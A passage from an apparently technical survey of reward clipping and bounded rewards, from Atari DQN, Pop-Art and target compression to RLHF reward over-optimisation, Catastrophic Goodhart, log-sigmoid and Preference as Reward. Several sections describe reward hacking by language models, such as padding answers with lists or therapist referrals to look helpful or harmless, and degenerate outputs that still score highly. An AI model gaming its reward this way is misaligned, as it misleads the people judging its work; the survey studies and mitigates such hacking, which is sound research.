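| Digits | Freeze a finished discriminator and add random errors as large as those of a learning one | Whether variance alone brings back the training gap |
| Digits | Save the discriminators from a normal run and use them, in the same order, to reward a new policy | Whether immaturity and drift matter when the new policy can't influence the discriminator |
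| Four Rooms | Compute the exact label probabilities from the current policy | Whether the linear reward wins even without discriminator errors |
| Four Rooms | Correct only the rewards that are too low, then in another run only those that are too high | Whether pessimism does most of the damage |

The Four Rooms grid is small enough to compute exact probabilities. For each of the 128 labels, a program can calculate how likely the policy is to be at each of the 104 squares over 20 steps, with five possible actions at each step. This takes about 1.3 million multiplications in total, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each label at each square. If the clipped linear reward still produced more skills than the clipped logarithm when both used these exact probabilities, reward noise could not be the reason.

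*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* reports a similar experiment on language models that reward themselves. It measures how large the reward errors are, how closely they follow the policy's own confidence, and whether they tend to make the reward too high or too low. It then separates these factors to find out how each affects training. No comparable experiment seems to exist for the clipped linear reward, and no independent group appears to have repeated the discriminator swap.

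### The linear reward in later work

The clipped linear reward has not become standard in skill discovery. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) still presents $\log q - \log p$ as the usual reward.

The most similar later method is the clipped language-model reward from Yu and colleagues, who seem to have developed it independently. Their method scored 55.4% on TheoremQA, a set of science problems that require theorems. Removing the subtraction and the clip lowered the score to 52.7%, and replacing the average token probability with a likelihood lowered it to 33.5%. As on the Minerva problems, most of the benefit came from averaging the token probabilities.

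Yu and colleagues also measured reward quality separately from the training result. People judged whether sampled answers to 100 questions were correct, and the researchers checked how often each reward ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. On general questions, a rule-based checker scored 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A trained verifier scored 0.69, and the probability reward scored higher than both. A similar measurement at several points in the digit experiment would show directly whether the linear reward ranks glimpses better than the other two.

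For the effect of variance alone, the cleanest evidence comes from Kwiatkowski and colleagues. One of their rewards samples an answer and gives 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Another gives the probability of the correct answer directly. The two have the same average, so they set the same goal, but the probability reward removes the luck of which answer the model happens to sample. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, with answers either sampled or built from the most likely token at each step:

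| Model and problem set | 0/1 reward, sampled | Probability reward, sampled | 0/1 reward, most likely | Probability reward, most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 41.4 | 41.4 | 42.7 | 44.2 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.4 | 53.3 | 55.9 | 56.5 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.5 | 28.5 | 28.6 | 31.8 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.6 | 36.8 | 38.3 | 38.7 |

Both rewards are meant to raise the sampled success rate, but the less noisy one didn't raise it any further. The policy trained on the less noisy reward did somewhat better when it always chose the most likely token, though each figure averages only two seeds. These runs used 32 responses per question, which already averages out much of the sampling noise. The result shows that reducing the reward's variance doesn't automatically produce a better policy, but it could still help when samples are scarce, or when the reward's errors are large and persistent,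 as a half-trained discriminator's often are.

Other researchers have bounded a discriminator's reward without making it linear. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a discriminator alongside a language model and clips the reward for each token to between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, which keeps negative rewards, unlike a clip at zero. To reduce noise in the discriminator itself, the method also updates it several times per policy update and trains it on stored examples from earlier rounds.

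The exact clipping limit may not matter much. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds a discriminator-based term to the reward to keep a policy close to a trusted reference policy. Making the limit ten times smaller or larger barely changed the results in all four test environments, for example 9.21 and 9.20 in one of them. This could be because the limit rarely affects typical rewards or because the term's exact size is unimportant.

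Li and colleagues did not test language models or regression-based reward models. The language-model studies partly fill the first gap, but they don't swap the discriminator. Logarithmic rewards are still used with language models. *GeneralThinker* (2026), for example, rewards a model's reasoning with the log-likelihood of the known answer. Regression-based reward models are a harder case because they output a number on an arbitrary scale instead of a probability for each label. They have no equivalent of $1/N$ to subtract and no natural maximum of 1, so someone has to choose both the baseline and the limits.

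## Reward clipping in Atari games and its cost

Li and colleagues changed a reward because the discriminator used to compute it made mistakes. The best-known case of reward clipping, in Atari games, had a different purpose. The reward there is the change in the game's score, which the emulator reports exactly, so researchers were not clipping it to correct errors.

### Why the deep Q-network clipped scores

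Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program called the deep Q-network (DQN) to play seven games from the screen image. For each possible action $a$ in a situation $s$, the network outputs an action value $Q(s,a)$, which predicts the discounted total reward that will follow. Training moves this prediction towards the target

$$Y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

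and the agent mostly picks the action with the highest value. The researchers wanted one learning rate to work for every game, although the games' scores differ enormously in scale. During training they therefore replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. The 2015 version of DQN clipped rewards to between −1 and 1, which comes to the same thing because Atari scores are whole numbers. Mnih and colleagues still tested their agents on the real scores, and they acknowledged that clipping could hurt performance because the agent couldn't tell large rewards from small ones.

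Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) explain in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* why the scale of the targets matters so much. The last layer of the network multiplies the output of the lower layers by a set of weights. Its update is proportional to the prediction error, which grows in proportion to the targets. The update to the lower layers is proportional to the error times the last layer's weights, which also have to grow with the targets, so doubling the targets quadruples this update. If targets rise from about 1 to about 1,600, the updates to the lower layers become roughly 2.6 million times as large, and no single step size suits both cases.

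The researchers measured typical update sizes in 57 games. With raw scores, the middle 95% of games covered more than six orders of magnitude. Clipping reduced this to almost four. The range stayed wide because clipping limits the size of each reward but not how often rewards arrive. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100, while a reward of 1 every thousand steps adds up to barely more than 1.

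### How clipping changes the goal

Almost every reward in Atari is at least 1 in size, so an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it scores rather than how many points it gets. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, but clipping reduces this to 1, the same as a pellet. Since the original reward was correct, clipping has introduced systematic reward noise of −1,599. The clipped reward is also an unsafe proxy in Skalse and colleagues' sense, because an agent that gives up a ghost to eat two pellets raises its clipped reward from 1 to 2 while lowering its score.

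*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives an even simpler example, a version of Bowling with a single throw in which the reward is the number of pins hit. Under clipping, any policy that always hits at least one pin is optimal.

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained an improved version of DQN once with clipped rewards and once with real scores, using Pop-Art to keep the updates manageable. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent did not favour ghosts over pellets and scored 2,711, while the agent trained on real scores learned to hunt ghosts and scored 4,964.

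In the shooting game Time Pilot, by contrast, the clipped agent scored 8,339 and the agent trained on real scores only 4,870. The agent trained on real scores learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a steadier strategy that earns more over a whole game.

Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99. The agents choose an action about 15 times a second, so a reward 12 seconds away counts for about a sixth of its value, and a reward a minute away counts for almost nothing. The final score isn't discounted, so the unclipped agent was also training on a proxy for it, and in Time Pilot the clipped proxy happened to lead to the better policy.

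### Pop-Art

Pop-Art normalises the targets $Y$ instead of clipping the rewards. It keeps running estimates of their mean $\mu$ and of their mean square $\nu$,

$$\mu_t = (1-\beta)\mu_{t-1} + \beta Y_t, \qquad \nu_t = (1-\beta)\nu_{t-1} + \beta Y_t^2, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \nu_t - \mu_t^2,$$

and trains the network to predict $(Y_t - \mu_t)/\sigma_t$. To recover the prediction in points, the program multiplies the network's output by $\sigma$ and adds $\mu$.

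On its own, this would cause a new problem, because every change in $\mu$ or $\sigma$ would change the predictions for all situations. Suppose $\mu = 10$ and $\sigma = 5$, and the network outputs 2 for some action, which means 20 points. If a large reward elsewhere moves the estimates to $\mu = 30$ and $\sigma = 50$, the same output would suddenly mean 130 points. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the weights $w$ and the bias $b$ of the last layer at the same moment:

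$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}.$$

The output becomes −0.2, and $50 \times (-0.2) + 30$ is again 20.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested the effect of adjusting the last layer on a toy problem. A network had to output the values of binary numbers up to 1,023, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Without normalisation, the network needed a small step size to remain stable on these outliers, so it learned very little between them. Normalising without adjusting the last layer allowed steps ten times as large, but each outlier made the network's predictions for the smaller numbers worse. Pop-Art learned quickly and preserved those predictions.

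Pop-Art also bounds the normalised targets, because each new target enters the running estimates before the network trains on it. If a target lies a distance $D$ from the old mean, it lies $(1-\beta)D$ from the new one, and the new variance is at least $\beta(1-\beta)D^2$. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives

$$\left|\frac{Y_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}}.$$

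With $\beta = 0.0001$, no normalised target can exceed 100 in size, however large the reward. Setting $\beta = 1/n$ gives a limit of $\sqrt{n-1}$, the same as for normalising within a group of $n$ responses. Unlike clipping, normalisation preserves the order of the action values, so a ghost is still worth more than a pellet.

### Games that improved and games that got worse

Across 57 games, Pop-Art with real scores did at least as well as clipping on 32. These are some of the scores from van Hasselt and colleagues:

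| Game | Random play | Human tester | Clipped rewards | Real scores with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,412 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 68 | 102 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

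In Star Gunner, the Pop-Art agent did slightly worse than random play, so training probably failed there. The comparison therefore mixes two effects of using real scores: they describe the goal better, but they can be harder to learn from.

Later experiments were more favourable to clipping. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) trained an actor-critic agent with eight random seeds per game. Learning from raw scores went very badly. Pop-Art did much better, and clipping did significantly better still, although Pop-Art beat clipping on several games, including Centipede. If clipping only fixed the scale of the updates, Pop-Art should have matched it. Hessel and colleagues suggest that scoring often is a good goal in many Atari games, perhaps because it makes learning easier.

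They also tested their agent, without retuning, on 28 simulated control tasks, where a full set of adaptive methods beat the usual Atari settings. The rewards in those tasks already lie between 0 and 1, so the result isn't evidence against clipping. The two agents also differed in how they handled discounting, repeated actions and observations.

Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, likewise got their best overall single-value results with clipping, though with only one seed per game. They note that clipping makes Bowling and Skiing impossible to solve. But they also found that an agent pursuing clipped rewards could get a higher real score even in Ms. Pac-Man, the standard example of the harm clipping does. How much harm clipping does in a game therefore depends on the agent as well as on the game's scoring rules.

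### One network for 57 games

The scale problem gets worse when a single network learns every game at once, because games with large returns dominate the shared updates. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) added Pop-Art to IMPALA, an actor-critic system that collects experience from many copies of the games in parallel. Each game had its own $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The estimated mean return went above 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never above 15 in Bowling.

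They measured human-normalised scores, on which random play is 0% and a human player 100%, and took the median over the 57 games:

| Agent | Clipped rewards | Real scores |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | about 60% | near 0% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110% | 101% |

The paper's summary of final results gives 107.0% or 93.7% for the last figure, depending on how the test games start. A version with separate value predictions for each game but no normalisation did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so the gain came from the normalisation, not the larger network.

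Plain IMPALA reversed the usual training gap. It reached 60% with clipped rewards but learned almost nothing on at least half the games with the real scores. Clipping helped here mostly by making the updates manageable, since Pop-Art did the same without clipping and lost only a few points when it used the real scores. Pop-Art also raised the result with clipped rewards from 60% to 110%, because games still differ in how often they give rewards.

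### Compressing targets instead of rewards

Pohlen and colleagues took another approach, now usually called target compression. They left the rewards alone and applied a squashing function to the total that the network has to predict:

$$h(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\big(\sqrt{|z|+1}-1\big) + 0.01z.$$

This turns 1 into 0.42, 100 into about 10 and 1,600 into 55. The training target becomes

$$h\big(r + \gamma\, h^{-1}(\max_{a'} Q(s',a'))\big).$$

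The program converts the next prediction back into points, adds the reward, and then compresses only the sum. The compression keeps different totals in the same order, so the best policy stays the same in a game without randomness.

When outcomes are random, compression can change the best policy, because the network learns the average of the compressed totals. Suppose one action always ends the game with 25 points, and another gives 64 points or nothing with equal probability. The second is worth 32 points on average. After compression, the first is worth 4.35 and the second only 3.85, so the agent chooses the first action, which has the lower average score. Pohlen and colleagues' proof that learning converges in random games requires a discount factor below about 0.02, but they trained with 0.999.

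Their agent still beat an average human player on 40 of 42 games. It also learned from human demonstrations, so compression explains only part of this result. In tests on six games, removing compression or replacing it with Pop-Art made the results significantly worse. The demonstrations may have put Pop-Art at a disadvantage, because they contain very large rewards from the start, before its running estimates have adapted.

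Compression then became the dominant way to train Atari agents on real scores, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021). Large agents such as R2D2, Never Give Up and Agent57 used it. DreamerV3 (2023), which trains its policy inside a learned model of the environment, uses a stronger compression called symlog, $\mathrm{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$, for the rewards and returns its networks predict. Symlog turns 1,600 into 7.4.

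### Return-based scaling

Schaul and colleagues keep both the rewards and the targets in points and divide only the prediction error by a scale $\sigma$, where

$$\sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}(R) + \mathrm{Var}(\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[G^2].$$

Here $R$ is the reward per step and $G$ is the return. The discount $\gamma$ varies because it drops to 0 at the end of a game, when no further reward can follow. This happens once per game, so $\mathrm{Var}(\gamma)$ is roughly $1/T$ for games of $T$ steps. Early in training, a network that still predicts more points at the end of a game makes an error about as large as a typical return. For example, if the rewards have a variance of 4, games last 100 steps and the average squared return is 10,000, then $\sigma^2 \approx 4 + 100$, and the program divides errors by about 10.

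Return-based scaling estimates these quantities from all the data seen so far, so its scale changes slowly. This helped in Asterix, where the six-digit score counter resets at a million. The reset gives the agent a sudden reward of −1,000,000, which clipping would reduce to −1. Pop-Art's faster estimates jumped and its performance collapsed repeatedly, while return-based scaling stayed stable.

The new scaling made no meaningful difference for an agent that learned a single set of action values. Schaul and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which already rescales each parameter's updates by their recent size. The scaling helped a lot when one network learned ten sets of values at once, one for each combination of five discounts with clipped or unclipped rewards. Without it, the largest errors would dominate learning. Before each game, this agent chose the set that seemed most likely to bring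 a high real score, so it could use clipped rewards in the games where they work better. This seems to explain a good part of its improvement.

### Rewards that grow during a game

Pop-Art and target compression deal mainly with differences between games. Dann and Thangarajah built two games in which rewards grow steeply as the player advances. In Ponglantis, the agent has to score 10 points at Pong before moving on to Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times as large. As soon as a Pop-Art agent reached Atlantis, $\sigma$ rose so much that the errors from Pong almost vanished, and the agent made little progress beyond Pong. An agent using target compression got somewhat further. In Exponential Pong, where each point already scored doubles the reward, both methods essentially failed.

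Their alternative, Spectral DQN, splits each reward into parts that all lie between −1 and 1. The parts have weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a larger reward fills more of them. For example, a reward of 6.5 becomes 1, 1 and 0.875, because $1 + 2 + 4 \times 0.875 = 6.5$. The network predicts a separate return for each part, and the agent chooses actions by the weighted sum of these returns. Every training signal is therefore bounded, but a ghost still counts for more than a pellet. Spectral DQN got much further in Ponglantis and learned to win comfortably at Exponential Pong.

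On six ordinary Atari games, Spectral DQN clearly beat both other methods in three and lost to compression in one, Centipede. In that game, losing a life triggers a stream of small rewards. Dann and Thangarajah suggest that the network had learned to associate small rewards with large ones, and so overestimated the value of losing a life.

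## Saturating rewards in training from human preferences

The reward for a chatbot trained from human preferences is only an estimate, unlike an Atari score. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot trains on the reward model's scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it usually includes a KL penalty to keep the chatbot close to the model it started from.

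### Scores learned from comparisons

Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The network gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The predicted probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function.

Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over pairs of responses that people compared. Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of 2 points predicts that 88% of people prefer the higher-scoring response, a lead of 4.6 predicts 99%, and a lead of 6.9 predicts 99.9%.

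The comparisons determine only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt. If we add 50 to every score for one prompt, the predictions and the loss stay the same, so a score of 3 can be good for one prompt and poor for another.

The scores also have no maximum. Lambert notes that the original model gives each item a positive strength, and the score is the logarithm of that strength, so it can be any number. Mroueh (2024) points out in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the reward is unbounded by construction because the network computes it with a linear output layer. Improving a response from 99% preferred to 99.9% preferred raises its score by 2.3 points, as much as improving it from 50% to 91%, although most readers would notice only the second improvement.

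### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimised against such a score for too long. Human judgements were too expensive for this, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, either with PPO or by sampling $n$ responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score (best-of-$n$).

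The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. Under the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The researchers chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

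Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty, like early stopping, changed how far the policy moved but not the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Independent Gaussian noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy were the gold score plus such noise, choosing responses with higher proxy scores would always raise the expected gold score, though by less than the proxy score rose.

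Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, has a similar problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' PPO formula to the win rates of policies trained with DPO and similar methods.

More comparisons help surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) model the true rewards of responses as independent Gaussian values with standard deviation $s$ in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They prove that no policy trained on $M$ comparisons within a KL divergence of $K$ can gain more true reward than

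$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p = 1$, then 300,000 comparisons limit the gain to 5.2 standard deviations, and doubling the data raises this to only 5.3. A KL divergence much larger than $\log(pM)$ has no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, this square-root-of-a-logarithm form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

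### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy away from unusual responses where the reward model is wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail if very large errors are not rare enough. The paper calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$ as $t$ grows.

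Their proof changes the starting policy so that it produces a response scoring above $t$ slightly more often, with probability $c/t$. This adds about $c$ or more to the average reward, however large $t$ is. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(\text{score} > t)}.$$

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost shrinks to zero. The table shows this for $c = 5$, which adds at least 5 points to the average in every row:

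| Score $t$ | How often the policy exceeds it | KL cost if $\Pr(\text{score}>t) = t^{-3}$ | KL cost if $\Pr(\text{score}>t) = e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 response in 20 | 0.49 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.0095 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.00014 | 5.0 |

With the heavy tail in the third column, the policy can stay almost identical to the starting model and still get a large average reward from a few greatly overrated responses. The other responses are only as good as before, so the higher reward brings no real improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

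The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. The researchers also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found scores that looked close to normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Making a chat model produce the best sequence 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised its average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find worse cases.

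If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit. But the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments fell, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments depended on the true reward. For example, a reward model might judge very good and very bad responses exactly but make large random errors on middling ones. The highest scores would then go mostly to middling responses with large positive errors, even though the errors are light-tailed and have mean zero.

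### The gain that a bounded reward allows

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. The reason is simple enough to derive here. Let the reward lie between 0 and $B$, let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy and $\pi$ the trained one. The gain in average reward is

$$\sum_y \big(\pi(y) - \pi_0(y)\big)\,r(y).$$

Some responses have become more likely and others less likely, and the total increase in probability equals the total decrease. Call this total $T$. The gain is largest if every response that became more likely earns $B$ and every other response earns 0, so it is at most $BT$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that $T \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Therefore

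$$\text{gain} \le B\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}{2}}.$$

Suppose a starting model earns 1 on half of its responses and 0 on the rest, and training raises the share earning 1 to 60%, increasing the average reward by 0.1. The KL divergence is $0.6\ln 1.2 + 0.4\ln 0.8 \approx 0.0201$, and with $B = 1$ the bound is $\sqrt{0.0101} \approx 0.100$, so the gain almost equals the bound. The policy that writes one extremely overrated response in 2,000 would now gain at most 0.0005 from it, instead of 5 or more.

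This limits the gain in the proxy reward but doesn't guarantee any gain in the true reward. In the example, the responses that earn 1 could be the worse half, and then people would like the trained model less. The bound must also apply to each response separately. Kwa and colleagues show that passing the average reward through a sigmoid doesn't help, because a policy can still use rare, enormous rewards to reach the flat part of the sigmoid with almost no KL divergence.

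The inequality also stops being useful at quite small KL divergences. At 2 nats, it limits the gain to $B$, which was already the largest gain possible, and RLHF runs often go well beyond 2 nats. Mroueh proves a similar limit even for unbounded rewards, provided their tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

Whether a bound on the reward restrains the policy in practice depends on the strength of the KL penalty. If $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the response's reward. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) use this in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* to show that the shortfall from training on a proxy grows exponentially with the size of the proxy's errors and with $1/\lambda$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the odds between two responses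 can change by a factor of at most $e^{1/\lambda}$. This limit is about 2.7 for $\lambda = 1$, about 22,000 for $\lambda = 0.1$, and $e^{200}$ for $\lambda = 0.005$, a value used in one of the experiments below. With a penalty that weak, the bound hardly restricts the best policy, so any benefit must come from how the bound affects the training process.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

A reward can also be limited on one side only. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response with score $r_{\text{ref}}$. They want the trained model to write responses as the starting model would if it wrote only good ones. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying each response's original probability by its probability of being good. Training with a KL penalty multiplies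 it by $e^{u/\lambda}$, where $u$ is the reward. With $\lambda = 1$, the two match if

$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

Other values of $\lambda$ make the same preference for good responses stronger or weaker.

The next table shows how much the optimal policy favours the better of two responses, relative to the starting model, when $\lambda = 1$. It includes a plain sigmoid for comparison.

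| Probability of beating the reference | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 against 0.99 | 10 times | 1.01 times | 1.01 times |
| 0.6 against 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.01 against 0.001 | 10 times | 10 times | 1.01 times |

With the raw score, the policy strongly favours the higher-scoring of two excellent responses, though the reward model probably can't reliably tell which is better. Both transformations remove this preference, but they differ at the bottom of the scale. The log-sigmoid has a maximum of 0 but no minimum, so it still rewards small improvements to terrible responses.

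The transformation also helps to combine rewards. Suppose one response beats its reference with probability 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness, and another does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores have the same sum. Adding the log-sigmoids corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 and 0.45, so the balanced response ranks higher.

Wang and colleagues tested this with PPO on a small PaLM 2 model, using separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. At every KL distance, the transformed reward led to higher win rates than the raw one, according to two judges not used in training. Policies trained on the transformed reward also used fewer shortcuts. Those trained on the raw reward often used lists to appear helpful, or referrals to a therapist or lawyer to appear harmless.

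Neither part of the transformation worked alone. Subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the theory predicts, because adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the best policy. The log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than the raw score. Scores for different prompts have different zero points, so the log-sigmoid flattened the reward too early on some prompts and not at all on others.

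### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) drop the logarithm in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), gives a response the reward

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{(m)}\big),$$

where the reference scores belong to $M$ responses that the starting model wrote to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each term is the predicted probability that a person prefers the new response to a reference response. The reward is therefore an estimated win rate against the starting model. The researchers normally use ten references, but one worked about as well.

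At the start of training, most centred rewards are near 0, where the sigmoid is steepest, with a slope of 0.25. For a response that scores 5 points above the reference, the slope is 0.007. Fu and colleagues want rewards to rise quickly at first and level off later because they found that hacking starts mainly at high scores.

Their main experiment trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, with PPO on about 33,000 examples. The reward model picked the better response in about 70% of test pairs. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's. These are the win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, in per cent and adjusted for response length:

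| Reward used in training | Limits of the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PAR | 0 to 1 | 70.8 |
| Min-max scaling by the lowest and highest scores so far | 0 to 1 | 67.0 |
| Average of several reward models' weights | none | 60.7 |
| Log-sigmoid | maximum 0, no minimum | 47.6 |
| Unshaped score | none | 0.1 |
| Hard clipping to within one standard deviation of the mean | a window around the mean | 0.0 |

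A win rate near zero means that training ruined the model. When a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, a model trained on unshaped scores wrote about "captivating cosmic threads" and "celestial gardens". Another model, asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, described the beaches at length and gave no prices.

The ranking of methods in the table doesn't match how tightly they limit the reward. Averaging reward models gave a much better result than hard clipping, though it leaves the reward unbounded. In other runs, bounded functions did worse when the researchers didn't subtract a reference score. For example, the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function between −1 and 1, gave a lower win rate on the raw score than on the centred reward. If the scores for a prompt are all around 6, the slope of a sigmoid there is 0.0025, a hundredth of its slope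 at 0, so the policy learns little from that prompt.

The log-sigmoid's result is surprising given its success with PaLM 2. Part of the reason may be the reference score, which Fu and colleagues, following Wang and colleagues, set at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores. This makes the log-sigmoid start to level off at a higher score than PAR does. If the starting model's scores have a standard deviation of 2, the log-sigmoid's slope is about 0.28 for a response 3 points above average, compared with 0.045 for a sigmoid centred at the average. The log-sigmoid also has no minimum, which could have destabilised the critic. Wang and colleagues compared rewards across many strengths of the KL penalty, so their comparison is less sensitive to one unlucky setting.

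### Why hard clipping may have failed

Hard clipping did no better than the unshaped score even though it limits every reward. The likely reason is in the algorithm, which computes the clipping window from the running mean $\mu$ and running standard deviation $s$ of the scores:

$$\mathrm{clip}(r,\ \mu - s,\ \mu + s).$$

The window therefore moves with the policy. Suppose the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2, so rewards can range from −2 to 2. Once the policy learns to score around 2, the mean rises to 2 and the window shifts to 0 to 4. A score of 4 now earns more than a score of 2, so the policy can keep increasing its reward by scoring higher. Each reward is bounded when the policy receives it, but the rewards have no fixed maximum over the whole run. PAR avoids this because its reference responses come from the starting model, which doesn't change.

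This explanation is an inference from the algorithm, but other results support it. Subtracting the running mean from the scores and then dividing by the running standard deviation also let proxy scores rise while win rates fell. Capping scores at a fixed ceiling, such as 5, reduced reward hacking, and lower ceilings reduced it more.

Min-max scaling also uses running statistics, but it came second. If it keeps the lowest and highest scores from the whole run, its range can widen but never narrow. When the range grows from 10 to 15 points, an improvement of 1 point earns 0.067 instead of 0.1, so as high scores widen the range, the reward gradually weakens relative to the KL penalty. A moving clip doesn't weaken the reward in this way.

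The narrow window may also have caused damage. If scores are roughly normal, about a third fall outside one standard deviation. Clipping gives nonsense the same reward as a weak response, which would make it harder for a failing policy to recover. Repeating the run with the window fixed at its initial position would show how much of the failure came from the window moving.

*ODIN* (2024) tests clipping rewards to the range from $-c$ to $c$. The researchers trained Vicuna-7B, a chat model, with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm without a critic. Longer responses tend to get higher scores from both reward models and AI judges, so the researchers compared win scores only between policies that wrote responses of similar length.

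Clipping rewards at a suitable limit $c$ improved PPO's win scores at response lengths close to the starting model's. The PPO runs compared limits of 2 and 4 with no clipping. A suitable limit also helped ReMax, but $c = 1$ slowed learning because better responses no longer received higher rewards. The right limit depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Reward clipping also changed which other settings worked best. A tighter limit on PPO's probability ratio raised win scores by about 2.5 points without reward clipping, but with it, ratio limits of 0.1 and 0.4 both did better than 0.2.

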